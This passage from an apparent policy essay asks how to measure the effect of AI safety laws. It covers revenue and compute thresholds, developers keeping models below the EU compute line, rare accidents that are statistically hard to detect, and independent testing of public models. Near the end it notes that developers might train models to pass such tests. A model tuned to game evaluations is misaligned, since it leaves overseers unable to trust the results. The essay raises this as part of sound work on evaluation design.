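If companies just above a legal threshold resemble those just below it in other ways, the difference in their conduct is the effect of the law and not of differences between volunteers and other companies. But the estimate applies only near the threshold. For California's law, that means companies with annual revenue of around $500 million, so the estimate would reveal little about OpenAI or Google. There may be only one or two frontier developers near that figure.

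The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations applies to models, which are more numerous than companies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that around 20 models appeared to be above it in early 2025. The paper also describes how developers can make a model more capable without using more computing power in training, and so stay below the threshold. If the developers most eager to avoid the law do this, the models just below the threshold will include some of the riskiest, and comparing them with models just above it will make the law look more effective than it is. A cluster of models just below the threshold would be a warning sign, but it would be hard to spot with so few models.

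Developers pay attention to such thresholds. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a model owner on Hugging Face who claimed that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply because the model's training had used fewer than 10²³ operations. That figure comes from a non-binding guideline, and the Act's definition of general-purpose models doesn't include a number.

Anticipation and spillovers also make thresholds less informative. A growing company that expects to pass $500 million next year may start to comply this year. If a company has one model above the EU's line and another below it, its safety staff will probably treat both much the same way.

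### Harms too rare to count

All these designs need an outcome that happens often enough to measure, and the harms that matter most are too rare. Suppose that each developer has a serious accident once in 20 years on average and that a law halves the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, a study would need to observe about 49 accidents among developers the law didn't cover and 24 among those it did. With six developers in each group, that would take more than 160 years. Even if 12 developers went five years without an accident, the risk for each could still be as high as 5 per cent a year.

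Because disasters are rare, researchers have to measure other outcomes, such as attempted thefts of model weights, failed safety tests or the time it takes to fix a known flaw. Each of these could improve without making a disaster less likely. Counts of reported incidents can also mislead, because a commitment to look for and report incidents can make signatories appear more dangerous than non-signatories.

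The UK's AI Security Institute, or a similar body, could avoid relying on developers' own reports by running the same tests on every model that the public can buy or download, whether or not its developer has signed anything. Developers could opt out only by withholding the model. The tests would miss models that companies use only internally. Developers might also learn to train for the tests, so the testers would need to keep some questions secret and replace them often.
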